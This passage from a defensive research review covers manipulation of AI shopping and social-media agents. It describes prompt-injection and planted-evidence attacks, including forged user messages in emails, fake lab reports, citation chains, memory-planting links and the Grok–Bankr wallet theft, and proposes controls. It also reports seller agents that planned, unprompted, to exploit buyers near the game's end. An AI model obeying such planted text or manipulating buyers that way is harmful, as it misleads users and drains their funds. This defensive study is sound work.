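These rates are far higher than those for hidden instructions in SearchGEO. Both shopping studies used models from 2025, which partly explains the gap. It probably also matters that the planted request is close to the user's own, since an agent that has to buy shoes anyway is unlikely to treat choosing one brand over another as disobeying the user.

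Product images can also sway an agent's choice. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, Wang and colleagues added a false promotion to the image of the least popular pack and changed nothing else. The agent then chose that pack 76.7% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a poor rating for the pack, the agent chose it 23.3% of the time.

### Markets where both sides are agents

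Sellers may soon have their own agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. Some businesses put fake awards, invented customer numbers, scare stories about rivals or prompt injections into their descriptions. The researchers measured completed sales by counting the payments each business received.

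Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected, and GPT-4.1 resisted most tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to a prompt injection that warned of a health emergency at rival restaurants. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and customer numbers.

Replying first gave sellers an even larger advantage. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. A seller can exploit this without lying. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models, unlike in Allouah and colleagues' tests with screenshots. The agents in the simulation could contact several businesses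 before they chose, which probably shifted the bias from the first name on the list to the first reply.

A seller's agent may manipulate buyers without being asked to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which sellers run on language models and buyers rely on reputations. The sellers weren't told to cheat, but every one planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad reputation can no longer hurt them, and 16.2% also intended to exploit the delay before a bad deal damages their reputation. These plans were found in the sellers' reasoning and don't show that buyers would have been fooled.

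### How much of this depends on retrieval?

| Study | What the score counted | Did the agent have to find the text first? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Share of the answer citing the page | No |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Place in the model's list | No |
| *SCI-Defense* | Place in the model's list | No |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Recommendations, with citations scored separately | Only in the GitHub test |
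| Buecheler and colleagues | Recommendation of one of two products | No |
| Allouah and colleagues | Product in the basket | No |
| Debi and colleagues | Place in the agent's list | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Purchases and other actions | Yes, within one shop |
| Bansal and colleagues | Payments | Only within a simulated directory |

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) confirms that most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. This isolates the effect of the wording but skips retrieval, where many sellers would fail. Even a retrieved page may not reach the model in full. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers often neglect how an engine extracts text from a page and how much of it fits into the prompt. If the engine cuts the page off early, a persuasive sentence near the bottom has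 no effect.

Wang and colleagues provide a rare estimate of how much an attack's success rate falls when the agent must first find the planted text. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs when BrowserUse started at the planted text, but in 70.8% when it started from the shop's home page. If the agent was equally easy to persuade in both cases, it reached the text in about 73% of the runs from the home page. More capable agents get lost less often, so they may reach more planted text.

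The loss is probably much greater on the open web, because a seller's page competes with every other page on the subject. A seller inside a marketplace has an easier task, because the shop already lists its product and an agent comparing every water filter on sale will read the description.

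## Tests of defences inside the agent

An operator can defend an agent by making the model less likely to obey outsiders' text, or by having the agent check whether that text is credible. According to Chen and colleagues, existing safety training deals mainly with obedience, although planted evidence did far more damage than injected orders in their experiment.

### Making the model ignore outsiders' orders

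Developers use three main methods against injected orders. *Training* shows the model many examples of material containing such orders and rewards the model for ignoring them. *Filters* are separate programs, often small language models, that read incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. *Separation* limits what outside text can do after the model has read it. For example, the agent can commit to a list of actions before it opens any web page, so that nothing on the page can add to the list.

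Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think training and filters are useful but can't guarantee security, and they put more trust in separation. One of their examples shows why separation protects a public-facing agent less. An assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss first plans two steps, reading the calendar and writing to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a third step, but it can change what the email says. Suppose Fern, the hiking agent, commits in the same way to searching for water filters, writing an answer and posting it. A water-filter seller only needs to change the wording of the post, which the plan leaves open.

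None of the three methods protects against planted evidence. A fake laboratory report contains no instruction for the model to resist or for a filter to find. Separation stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions, but the agent still needs that text as information to answer the question. Fern can therefore repeat the fake report's finding even when every part of the system works as designed.

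### Injection scores and endorsement rates

Developers publish prompt injection results in *system cards*, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If each scenario was one independent trial, all 129 attacks would still fail about one time in twenty even with a true attack success rate of 2.3%. According to Schneier, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, in 16.5%.

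OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. Small differences between the GPT-5.6 models depend on the test. Terra and Luna, the other two models, did slightly better than Sol on the indirect attacks, but Gray Swan's benchmark rated Sol the most robust of the family.

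Both companies have since released newer models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety results, reports that Astra resists injections better than Sol did. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 has separate sections on prompt injection and on malicious influence campaigns, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic describes the equivalent influence tests for Mythos 5.1 as covering whether a model will run an influence operation itself, rather than whether an outsider can mislead it into endorsing something.

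All the percentages above count injected instructions that worked, not recommendations that a model based on false evidence. Bi and colleagues' experiment with invented brands measured those recommendations for two of the same models.

| Model | Injection success, one attempt | Injection success within 15 attempts | Endorsed an invented brand with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 51.6% |
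| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 46.8% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap between the injection columns and the last column means little. Comparing the models is more informative. Opus 4.8 was several times harder to inject than Sol but endorsed invented brands about as often (the small difference in the last column could easily be chance). There is no sign here that models which resist injected instructions also resist false evidence, though two models are too few to settle the question.

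### A warning prompt and a different harness

Chen and colleagues tested two defences on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 with the 44 questions and six attacks from their main experiment.

One defence was a warning at the start of the agent's instructions, based on guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. The warning told the agent to do three things:

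- rank sources on a five-level scale and check that a website really belongs to the institution it names
- accept a claim only if two or three independent sources support it
- treat everything on the web as potentially hostile and flag anything that looks like an injection.

The warning therefore covered both following instructions and accepting claims. The other defence replaced the researchers' simpler harness with OpenClaw, run close to its default settings. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. "All attacks" also includes the three attacks that used hidden text or a misleading search summary.

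| Backend | Attack | No defence | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All attacks | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| | Forged authority | 27.3 | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| | Agreeing sources | 72.7 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| | Citation chain | 65.9 | 68.2 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All attacks | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| | Forged authority | 22.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| | Agreeing sources | 34.1 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
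| | Citation chain | 61.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All attacks | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| | Forged authority | 25.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| | Agreeing sources | 29.5 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| | Citation chain | 45.5 | 25.0 | 43.2 |

The warning lowered the overall endorsement rate on every backend, but its effect on openly planted evidence varied. On Gemini it prevented a net 18 endorsements, 10 of which had come from hidden text or misleading summaries. Endorsements based on openly planted evidence fell only from 73 to 65 out of 132. On MiniMax they fell from 44 to 16, so a plain instruction to scrutinise sources can help substantially with some models.

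The warning made the attack with three planted pages less successful on all three backends, even though those pages looked independent and so appeared to satisfy the rule about two or three independent sources. The advice on ranking sources may explain this, but the researchers didn't test the parts of the warning separately. The citation chain was the hardest attack to stop. Even with the warning, it worked on at least a quarter of the questions on each backend.

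The comparison also didn't measure whether the warning made the agents more likely to reject genuine products. This is a realistic danger, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had dismissed the real OpenClaw software even without the warning.

OpenClaw made DeepSeek and MiniMax more resistant to manipulation but made Gemini less resistant. Attacks using forged authority succeeded against Gemini on 26 of 44 questions with OpenClaw, up from 12 without it. This rise of 31.8 percentage points is probably too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues didn't find out which part of OpenClaw caused it. Operators therefore can't assume that a harness that protects one model will protect another.

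The researchers also had to tell the agents in OpenClaw to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. An agent that doesn't search can't read a planted page, so the agents would probably have scored very well in the unmodified harness without being any better at judging evidence.

### Checking where a claim comes from

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts can supplement checks on evidence but can't replace them. They propose three kinds of check. *Provenance tracking* records who published each page and where its information came from. An *independence check* tests whether sources that agree share an origin. A *citation check* tests whether each cited document exists and supports the claim.

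In Fern's case, the harness might find that the testing laboratory's website is a month old, that the review and the forum thread both took their figures from that site, and that no accreditation body lists the laboratory. The website, review and thread would then count as one unsupported claim instead of three separate sources.

The researchers didn't build or test these checks, and each would make mistakes. An attacker can hide the common origin of three pages by writing them so that they don't mention each other. An honest company with a new product may also have a new website and only one test report, so a strict check would penalise it along with fraudulent companies.

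Telling the model where each report came from is not enough either. The small model that Boots tested had this information and still verified most of the unsupported claims. A larger model might do better, but it seems safer to have ordinary software count the independent sources and pass the model only the result.

### Isolating each review

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through the design of an assistant that reads product reviews in an online shop and summarises each product's strengths and weaknesses.

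The simplest design puts all the reviews into one prompt. A single review containing an instruction to recommend filter B can then influence everything the model writes, including what it says about B's rivals. If the designers asked the model to quote a review for every strength and weakness, shoppers could check the praise for B, but they couldn't see why the model left out filter A. Attackers could also learn which kinds of review get quoted and write more of them.

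The third design is called *map-reduce*, after a method for splitting large computations among many machines. One version would work like this:

1. The shopper or the model chooses a fixed list of categories, such as "good price" and "easy to use", before the model reads any reviews.
2. A separate copy of the model reads each review. It has no tools and sees no other review.
3. The copy answers yes or no for each category, and ordinary software discards any other output.
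4. The software adds up the answers for each product and recommends the products with the highest scores.

Suppose a review of filter B contains an instruction to call filter A dangerous. The copy of the model that reads the review may well obey, but it can return only yes-or-no answers about B, so it can't pass on a claim about A. At most, the attacker gets a "yes" in every category for B, which an ordinary glowing review would also have achieved.

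The design gives an ordinary glowing review as much weight when it is false as when it is true. If 120 of 200 genuine reviews call the filter easy to use, one fake review raises the share from 60% to 60.2%, and a hundred fakes raise it to 73%. New products are easier to promote this way. If two of four reviewers like the filter, one fake raises the share from 50% to 60%. The seller can also post false complaints on a rival's page, because the design confines each review to the product it appears under but doesn't check who wrote it.

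The old problem of fake reviews remains, but this is still an improvement because a shop can limit fakes by accepting reviews only from customers who bought the product. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from obeying cleverly written instructions.

This design makes the assistant less useful. If twenty buyers report that the filter leaks after six months and no category covers leaks, the recommendation won't reflect their reports. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer the design as a pattern and don't measure how well its recommendations serve shoppers. The design also suits only narrow jobs. Fern answers unpredictable questions in its own words from whatever pages it finds, and few people would follow an account that posted only tallies.

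### Will agents always fall for injection?

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that efforts to separate instructions from data will fail for autonomous agents. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the claim is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. A defence that ignores all such claims also blocks honest requests.

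Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of them, for example by pretending that a request comes from the user.

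Suppose an agent sees exactly the same text and gets the same results from every check it can run in two situations. It should act in one, but in the other an attacker has faked the context. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It is therefore fooled by the attack with probability *p* and rejects the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that acts 10% of the time is fooled by 10% of the fakes and rejects 90% of the honest requests.

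This is correct, but it supports less than the title suggests. The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. Suppose a filter maker sends Fern a laboratory report that could be genuine or forged. If the laboratory publishes a list of its reports, Fern can look up the report's number and tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but their proof does not show this.

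Their experiments are stronger evidence against present defences than against defence in general. They wrote 8,400 emails in pairs that differed by one clause. In each pair, the clause in one email claimed that the user had already authorised a reply, and the clause in the other didn't. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter then scored how suspicious the emails were. The older version rated a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it 43% of the time, and the newer version did so 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The filters had access only to the emails, not to what the user had really authorised, so they could hardly have done well.

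The test of training is more ambiguous. SecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 model that its developers trained to resist injections. When the user asked only for a summary, SecAlign still replied to 88.2% of the emails with the false claim, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. But it also replied to 85.1% of the neutral emails, compared with 49.8% for Llama. The training seems to have made the model more likely to reply to emails in general, while the false claim raised the reply rate by only a few percentage points.

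The most alarming result comes from an adaptive attack, in which one model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs. It got an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Without further changes, the successful emails also worked in 92.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. The same Claude model endorsed nothing in SearchGEO, where the attacker couldn't adapt to it.

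The attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions, and its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted part of an email. The harness could catch this by searching the user's sent mail, so the experiment mostly exploited the absence of a check that could have been installed. When the attacker was not allowed to forge messages or claim prior agreement, it rarely succeeded against Claude. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases against the older GPT-5.2, though some of those emails broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

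Clear instructions from the user also helped. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12%.

The trade-off between the two errors is also easier to accept for endorsements than for refunds. An employee with an approved refund has a right to the money, while a follower who asks Fern about water filters loses little if Fern leaves out an unknown brand and recommends an established one. An operator can therefore set p close to zero for products the agent can't verify. This would mostly hurt honest newcomers, who would find it harder to get their first recommendation.

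### Protecting what an assistant remembers

"Summarize with AI" buttons plant notes in an assistant's memory. An operator can intervene before or after a note is stored. Microsoft says that Copilot filters out known injection patterns and lets users view and delete what it has stored.

Visible memories help only people who look at them, and Microsoft admits that many users wouldn't know how to check. A note that calls a company a trusted source looks harmless in a list of genuine preferences, and a user who clicked a button months ago may not remember whether they asked for the note. The assistant could make suspicious notes easier to spot by showing when each one was saved and which link it came from.

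Such a note can also do more damage than the company intended. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has stored the whole site as authoritative may also trust whatever strangers post there.

Asking users before saving the note would let them reject it at the best moment, when they know they wanted only a summary. Microsoft doesn't list confirmation among Copilot's safeguards. However, people get used to clicking "yes", and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions. An assistant could ask less often by seeking approval only for notes that favour a company, product or source.

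If a filter searches for telltale words in the prompts that arrive with a link, a promoter can evade it by using other words. The origin of the text is a better signal, because the assistant can tell that the text came with a link and wasn't typed by the user. It could run the summary as usual but refuse to save anything until the user has typed something. Microsoft gives no figures for how well any of its safeguards work.

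It also advises users to consider clearing the memory if they have clicked questionable links. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents follow a user's wishes better when they have a record of earlier requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that exceeded its permission when it had no history, and 7.0% when it had one. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. An outsider who shapes the early history could exploit this against the user, so deleting individual notes seems better than clearing the whole memory.

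### Correcting the reports built on a false source

When an operator discovers that a source was false, other agents may already have repeated its claim. Boots tested two ways to correct them, using twelve agents that researched, checked and published short briefs. In each of 30 runs, a false report entered the system and some agents built further reports on it. All twelve then received a correction. One version named only the original source, and the other also listed the later reports that depended on it.

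| Outcome | Correction named only the source | Correction also named the dependent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions still invalid | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 29 of 360 (8.1%) |
| Invalid reports that their authors repaired | 16 of 63 | 36 of 63 |

The same agents received a notice in both versions, so the improvement didn't come from reaching more of them. But the notices with the list were also longer and more specific, and either difference might explain part of the effect. Removing an agent's earlier conversation did not replace a good correction. Agents without their earlier conversation made the right decision in 47.5% of cases, compared with 51.7% for agents that kept it.

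All twelve agents ran on the same small model, worked on only two kinds of fictional brief and had one chance to reconsider. The method also needs a record of which reports relied on which source. Boots had one because the system logged every citation, but on the open web, a blogger who repeats a fake laboratory's figures may not say where they came from. An operator could still keep this record for its own agent. If Fern's harness saved the sources behind every post, the operator could find and correct every post that relied on the fake laboratory.

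In all 90 cases where a coordinating agent had started from misleading material, it still asked to do something nobody had approved, whichever correction it had received. Reminding the agents of their permissions didn't change this. A program outside the model checked each request against the recorded permissions and blocked all the unapproved ones.

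## Controls on what an agent with a following may post, hold and trigger

Some manipulation will succeed no matter how well the model resists it. The harm then depends on what the agent can post, what it owns and what its posts can trigger. An operator can limit all three without making the model better at spotting lies.

There is little evidence that such controls work. Most of it comes from Truth Terminal's creator, the trading bot Bankr and X, all of whom responded after an outsider had succeeded. None of them published a before-and-after comparison, and most accounts of the fixes come from the people who made them, relayed by the cryptocurrency trade press. If no attack succeeds in the year after a fix, the fix may have worked or attackers may have lost interest. Bankr's case is more informative because one of its fixes disappeared, and then a theft occurred that the fix would have prevented.

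### Reviewing posts before they go out

Andy Ayrey said he approved Truth Terminal's posts, but that did not stop the bot from endorsing GOAT. He had asked it for its opinion of the token himself, and nobody independent reviewed the answer before the bot posted it. He also owned some GOAT, though CoinDesk quotes him as saying he kept his holdings low on purpose so that his incentives would not become "overly captured by greed". His holdings were a tiny share of the supply but worth $490,000 on paper, and the dollar value probably affects a reviewer's judgement more than the percentage does.

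A reviewer who holds none of the assets the agent discusses and earns no commission from sellers has no conflict of interest, but still has to recognise an endorsement. This can be hard, since the Truth Terminal post that moved the RUSSELL token was a question about a dog. The reviewer could search for tokens that share a name with anything in a draft, but with so many memecoins, ordinary words would constantly cause false alarms. A sudden rise in one word among the agent's mentions is probably a better warning. Somebody had spammed Truth Terminal with "Russell", and counting the words in its mentions would have shown this.

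No operator can read everything a busy assistant writes, so operators have to decide which drafts to hold for review. One person would need about 940 hours to read the 169,137 Grok exchanges that Bobek and colleagues collected, at 20 seconds each.

Bankr's *twitter-agent*, a set of instructions for people who run their own X agents, gives a detailed example. The agent sends a draft to its owner on the messaging app Telegram, instead of posting it, if the draft

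- tags Bankr's bot
- contains a wallet address, or the word "send" next to a token's ticker
- replies to an account with more than 50,000 followers
- replies to an account the owner has flagged, such as another agent with a wallet.

The agent also ignores both requests for financial advice and accounts that promote unrelated tokens. Bankr recommends posting by hand five to ten times before automating anything, then automating one task at a time.

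These rules protect the agent's wallet better than its audience. Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT contained no address, payment order or tag, so those checks would have let it through. To protect followers, the operator has to hold drafts that name an asset, a price or a seller. Holding such drafts would have stopped the GOAT endorsement but not the question about Russell. The rule about large accounts would probably have sent that question to a person, because it was addressed to the head of Coinbase. That person would still have needed to know about the token.

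In Bankr's recipe for answering mentions, a single agent reads the last 50 mentions, drafts replies, checks them against the rules and posts those that pass. A mention written to manipulate the agent into an endorsement might also cause it to skip the check. It would be safer for ordinary software to run the check and hold the posting credentials, so that the model can only submit drafts.

An operator can go further and separate the component that reads replies from the one that writes posts. The reading component might pass on only a topic from a fixed list and a count, such as 400 mentions of dogs, so the writing component would never receive the word "Russell". But the account could no longer banter with followers, which was much of Truth Terminal's appeal. Separation helps even less with an assistant like Grok, which can't translate or summarise a stranger's text without repeating its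 contents.

A delay before posting gives the operator time to notice a flood of similar mentions. It also makes timing harder for traders. The buyer Arkham traced bought RUSSELL two minutes before the post. With a random delay of one to six hours, that buyer would have had to hold a volatile token for much longer. But a delay achieves little if nobody looks at the queue. None of these operators is known to have tried one. A delay would suit an account that posts a few times a day. Grok typically answers within a minute, and an hour's wait would make it nearly useless for checking claims in a live thread.

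### Gifts and published holdings

A wallet on a public blockchain generally can't reject incoming tokens. An operator can only return them or lock them away and make sure nothing depends on them.

According to CryptoRank, Truth Terminal's wallet held more than 500 donated memecoins by early 2025, worth a total of $43 million on paper, and selling them would have essentially killed the projects behind them. But keeping the tokens gives their promoters something to advertise. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold Fartcoin privately, on condition that the buyer "held responsibly" what it bought. The private sale may have avoided a sudden crash, but the buyer's promise is vague, and the buyer wants to make money.

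Ayrey's better decision was to keep the wallet out of the bot's reach. Blockworks noted in 2024 that Truth Terminal could not sign transactions. A stranger could influence its posts but couldn't get it to give its tokens away. This arrangement is somewhat less convenient for the operator, and the bot can't trade, although some of its followers hoped it would.

Gifts to Grok's wallet did more damage because Bankr unlocked functions according to what a wallet contained. Bankr has since changed this rule for the membership NFT that the wallet reportedly received before the 2026 theft. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a third-party copy of the company's documentation, describes the original membership NFTs as collectibles that no longer grant membership, which now requires a paid subscription. An attacker can therefore no longer unlock functions in a wallet by sending it one of these NFTs.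 CryptoSlate recommends the general version of this control, which is a separate review whenever a wallet is about to gain a new capability.

Publishing holdings is easy, whatever the law requires. Ayrey disclosed his GOAT holdings on 21 October 2024, ten days after the bot endorsed the token. In a statement quoted by IQ.wiki, he said he wanted to protect people who had followed the hype, and that trading on his "insider knowledge" would go against his integrity. According to The Defiant, he also promised not to sell until he had released a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement.

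Followers could use such a disclosure to discount an endorsement, but only if they see it before they buy. The disclosure would have been more useful on the bot's profile from the day Ayrey received the tokens. A published list can also attract more gifts, since a place on it is free publicity. The operator could reduce that incentive by announcing in advance that it locks all gifts and that the agent never mentions them.

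### Links in an assistant's replies

Nati Tal, the Guardio researcher who described the "Grokking" scheme, told X about it in September 2025. ThaiCERT wrote on 5 September that fixes were under way, but it isn't publicly known whether X completed them. Scammers hid their links in the small "From:" field, but Tal's complaint was broader, and he wrote in a post reproduced by ForkLog that X did not scan for malicious links at all.

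ThaiCERT recommends scanning every field of a post and filtering the links in Grok's replies. Scanning stops a bad link when the scammer uploads the video, while filtering also catches links that Grok picks up elsewhere, such as from a web page. Before Grok posts, the harness would extract each link, follow any redirects and compare the destination with a list of known malicious sites. If a link failed this check, Grok could still answer the question without making the address clickable.

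Such a filter slows replies slightly and will sometimes remove a legitimate link. It will also miss new sites nobody has reported, and sites that show scanners a harmless page and people a dangerous one. X didn't allow links in adverts, so a simpler rule that could avoid some of this detection work is to stop Grok from posting clickable links under them. Scammers could move to unpaid posts, but they would lose the audience they had been paying for.

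### Why Bankr's block failed

Bankr stopped responding to Grok in March 2025. Its founder said Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet", according to Coinlive. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports nearly the same statement. His diagnosis was sound, but the change only blocked Grok's instructions to Bankr. The wallet stayed open and kept collecting fees from DRB trades.

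By May 2026 the block was gone because Bankr's developers hadn't carried it over when they rewrote the agent. No limit on amounts or recipients stopped the transfer of 3 billion DRB either. The developers could have caught the missing block with an automated test, which software teams commonly run after every change. The test would send the new version a payment order from Grok's account and alert them if the agent obeyed.

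After the theft Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok. It also pointed wallet owners to three optional controls, which BeInCrypto describes as newly introduced and CryptoSlate as already available:

- a list of internet addresses from which a program may use the owner's API key (a password for software)
- keys with limited permissions
- a switch that stops Bankr from acting on an account's replies on X.

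Only the switch that turns off orders from X addresses the Grok theft. The order arrived as a public post and needed no API key, so restrictions on keys would have made no difference. Bankr didn't turn off orders from X for everyone, so each owner has to do it, and nobody at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet.

Bankr creates wallets automatically, so an operator may have one without having chosen to. If the operator neglects it, the wallet has only the protections that are on by default. May's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a case study by the company that supplies the wallets, presents automatic creation as a convenience, which it is for ordinary users.

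### Limits that a post can't change

Bankr's present default limits would have protected Grok's wallet much better. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists them as $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The stolen DRB was worth about $174,000, so the transfer would have failed, and a thief who took $500 a day would have needed 348 days to empty the wallet. Bankr must have introduced the limits after the theft, or they didn't apply to Grok's wallet. A list of permitted recipients would be stricter, but it is off by default.

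According to documentation that Bankr published on GitHub, its software applies the limits to every transaction as it leaves the wallet, whether the order came from a chat, a post or a program. If it can't establish a token's price, it rejects the transaction. Otherwise, somebody could drain an obscure memecoin from the wallet without the transfer counting against the limit. A newly permitted recipient has to wait 24 hours by default. The owner can change these settings only by logging in on the web, so an outsider can't raise the limit by getting Grok to post a sentence.

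Other wallet providers use similar designs. Binance lets an agent read its limits but not change them. MetaMask can hold a suspicious transaction until the owner approves it by phone app or email. Circle sets a default cap of 100 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) a month, but the cap covers only USDC and its euro equivalent. The cap wouldn't have limited a transfer of DRB, but Circle's optional list of permitted addresses could have blocked one.

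A spending limit can also reduce the loss when a deception succeeds. Solana Compass' *When an AI Agent Gives Away $250,000 in Crypto* explains how a stranger asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, and received far more. The agent had lost track of the conversation after a crash and got its decimals wrong. It sent about 5% of its token's supply, which the stranger sold for around $40,000. A $500 limit would have blocked that transfer while still allowing the $320 he asked for.

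These limits slow down honest users. Someone who wants to move $5,000 has to log in and raise the limit first, and a trading agent may miss a price while it waits for approval. The limits also depend on the security of the operator's login, because an attacker who reaches the approval screen can approve transfers too. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an agent that comments on token trends, and used prompts to make it transfer about 55 ETH, then worth around $100,000. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) reports that the operator responded with security upgrades and new keys.

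Bankr's renewed block covers only one named account, so any other assistant that repeats strangers' words in public could set off the same chain. A more general rule would be never to treat another bot's public text as authorisation. X requires automated accounts to label themselves, so Bankr could ignore orders from labelled accounts unless the owner had opted in. This would inconvenience some customers, since Bankr sells itself as a financial service for AI agents, but they could still send orders privately with a key.

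CryptoSlate suggests that the assistant's operator also remove text that looks like a command to another tool from public replies. If Grok had left the @ sign off Bankr's handle, the translation would have been just as readable, and Bankr would probably not have treated it as a command.

### Corrections that arrive after the trade

A correction can reduce the outsider's profit, which comes from people who buy later, but it can't reverse a token transfer or refund anyone who has already bought a memecoin.

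In the earlier example of a trading pool, followers spent $50,000 after the agent's mention, and the outsider made about $10,300 on a $10,000 purchase. If the operator instead posts a correction after followers have spent $10,000, and nobody buys after that, the outsider makes about $1,800 by selling then. If the followers sell next, they lose about $1,800 in total, compared with about $10,300 without the correction.

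Corrections therefore need to be fast. The RUSSELL trader sold over two hours, so a correction after ten minutes might have removed much of the $20,000 profit, but by the next morning it would have been too late to remove any. To reach the people who saw the original post, the correction also has to come from the same account and appear in the same thread.

Some evidence suggests that traders listen to operators. According to BeInCrypto's figures, GOAT regained more than half of its loss after Ayrey explained the bot's spelling mistakes, although the price might have recovered anyway. If a correction can move a price that much, anyone who knows about it beforehand can profit. The person who writes corrections should therefore have no more of a stake in the token than the person who reviews posts.

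### Four cases against ten controls

In the table, "blocked" means the control would have stopped the event as it actually occurred, "reduced" means it would have made success less likely or less profitable, and "missed" means it would have had little or no effect. The entries are judgements, since operators had not tried most of these controls.

| Control | GOAT endorsement, 2024 | RUSSELL post, 2024 | Links repeated by Grok, 2025 | Transfer from Grok's wallet, 2026 |
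|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back posts that name an asset, price or seller | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| Review by someone with no stake | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Wait an hour before posting | Missed | Reduced | Missed | Missed |
| Separate the reader of replies from the writer of posts | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| Lock gifts and give them no effect on permissions | Missed | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
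| Publish holdings in advance | Reduced | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scan links in replies | Missed | Missed | Reduced | Missed |
| Ignore orders in other bots' posts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| Limit spending to $500 a day | Missed | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| Correct promptly in public | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Missed |

Some entries depend on disputed or missing facts. Locking gifts would have blocked the 2026 transfer only if the membership was a gift and the transfer required it. Separation would not have stopped the GOAT endorsement, because the operator asked the question himself, but it would have weakened the later flood of mentions. Independent review is rated "reduced" in every case because a reviewer might have misjudged Truth Terminal's posts and could have read only a fraction of Grok's.

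The transfer has the most "blocked" entries because software can recognise a payment order and check its amount and recipient. An endorsement is harder to recognise, since it can look like an ordinary post, such as a question about a dog. Operators can therefore protect an agent's wallet more reliably than they can protect its followers.

The table also overstates how well the controls would work, because an attacker who knew about them would adapt. If Ayrey had held back every post that named a token, GOAT's promoters could have sought posts about Goatseus Maximus, the character the token was named after, instead. The bot had already called that character "a great meme", and traders would have understood the reference.

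### What review does to an agent's appeal

Many people follow an agent like Truth Terminal because they think no human is in charge, so an operator might fear that human review will drive them away. The Defiant reports that GOAT fell nearly 60% after the bot made a typing error, losing more than $150 million of market capitalisation. This looks like strong support for that fear.

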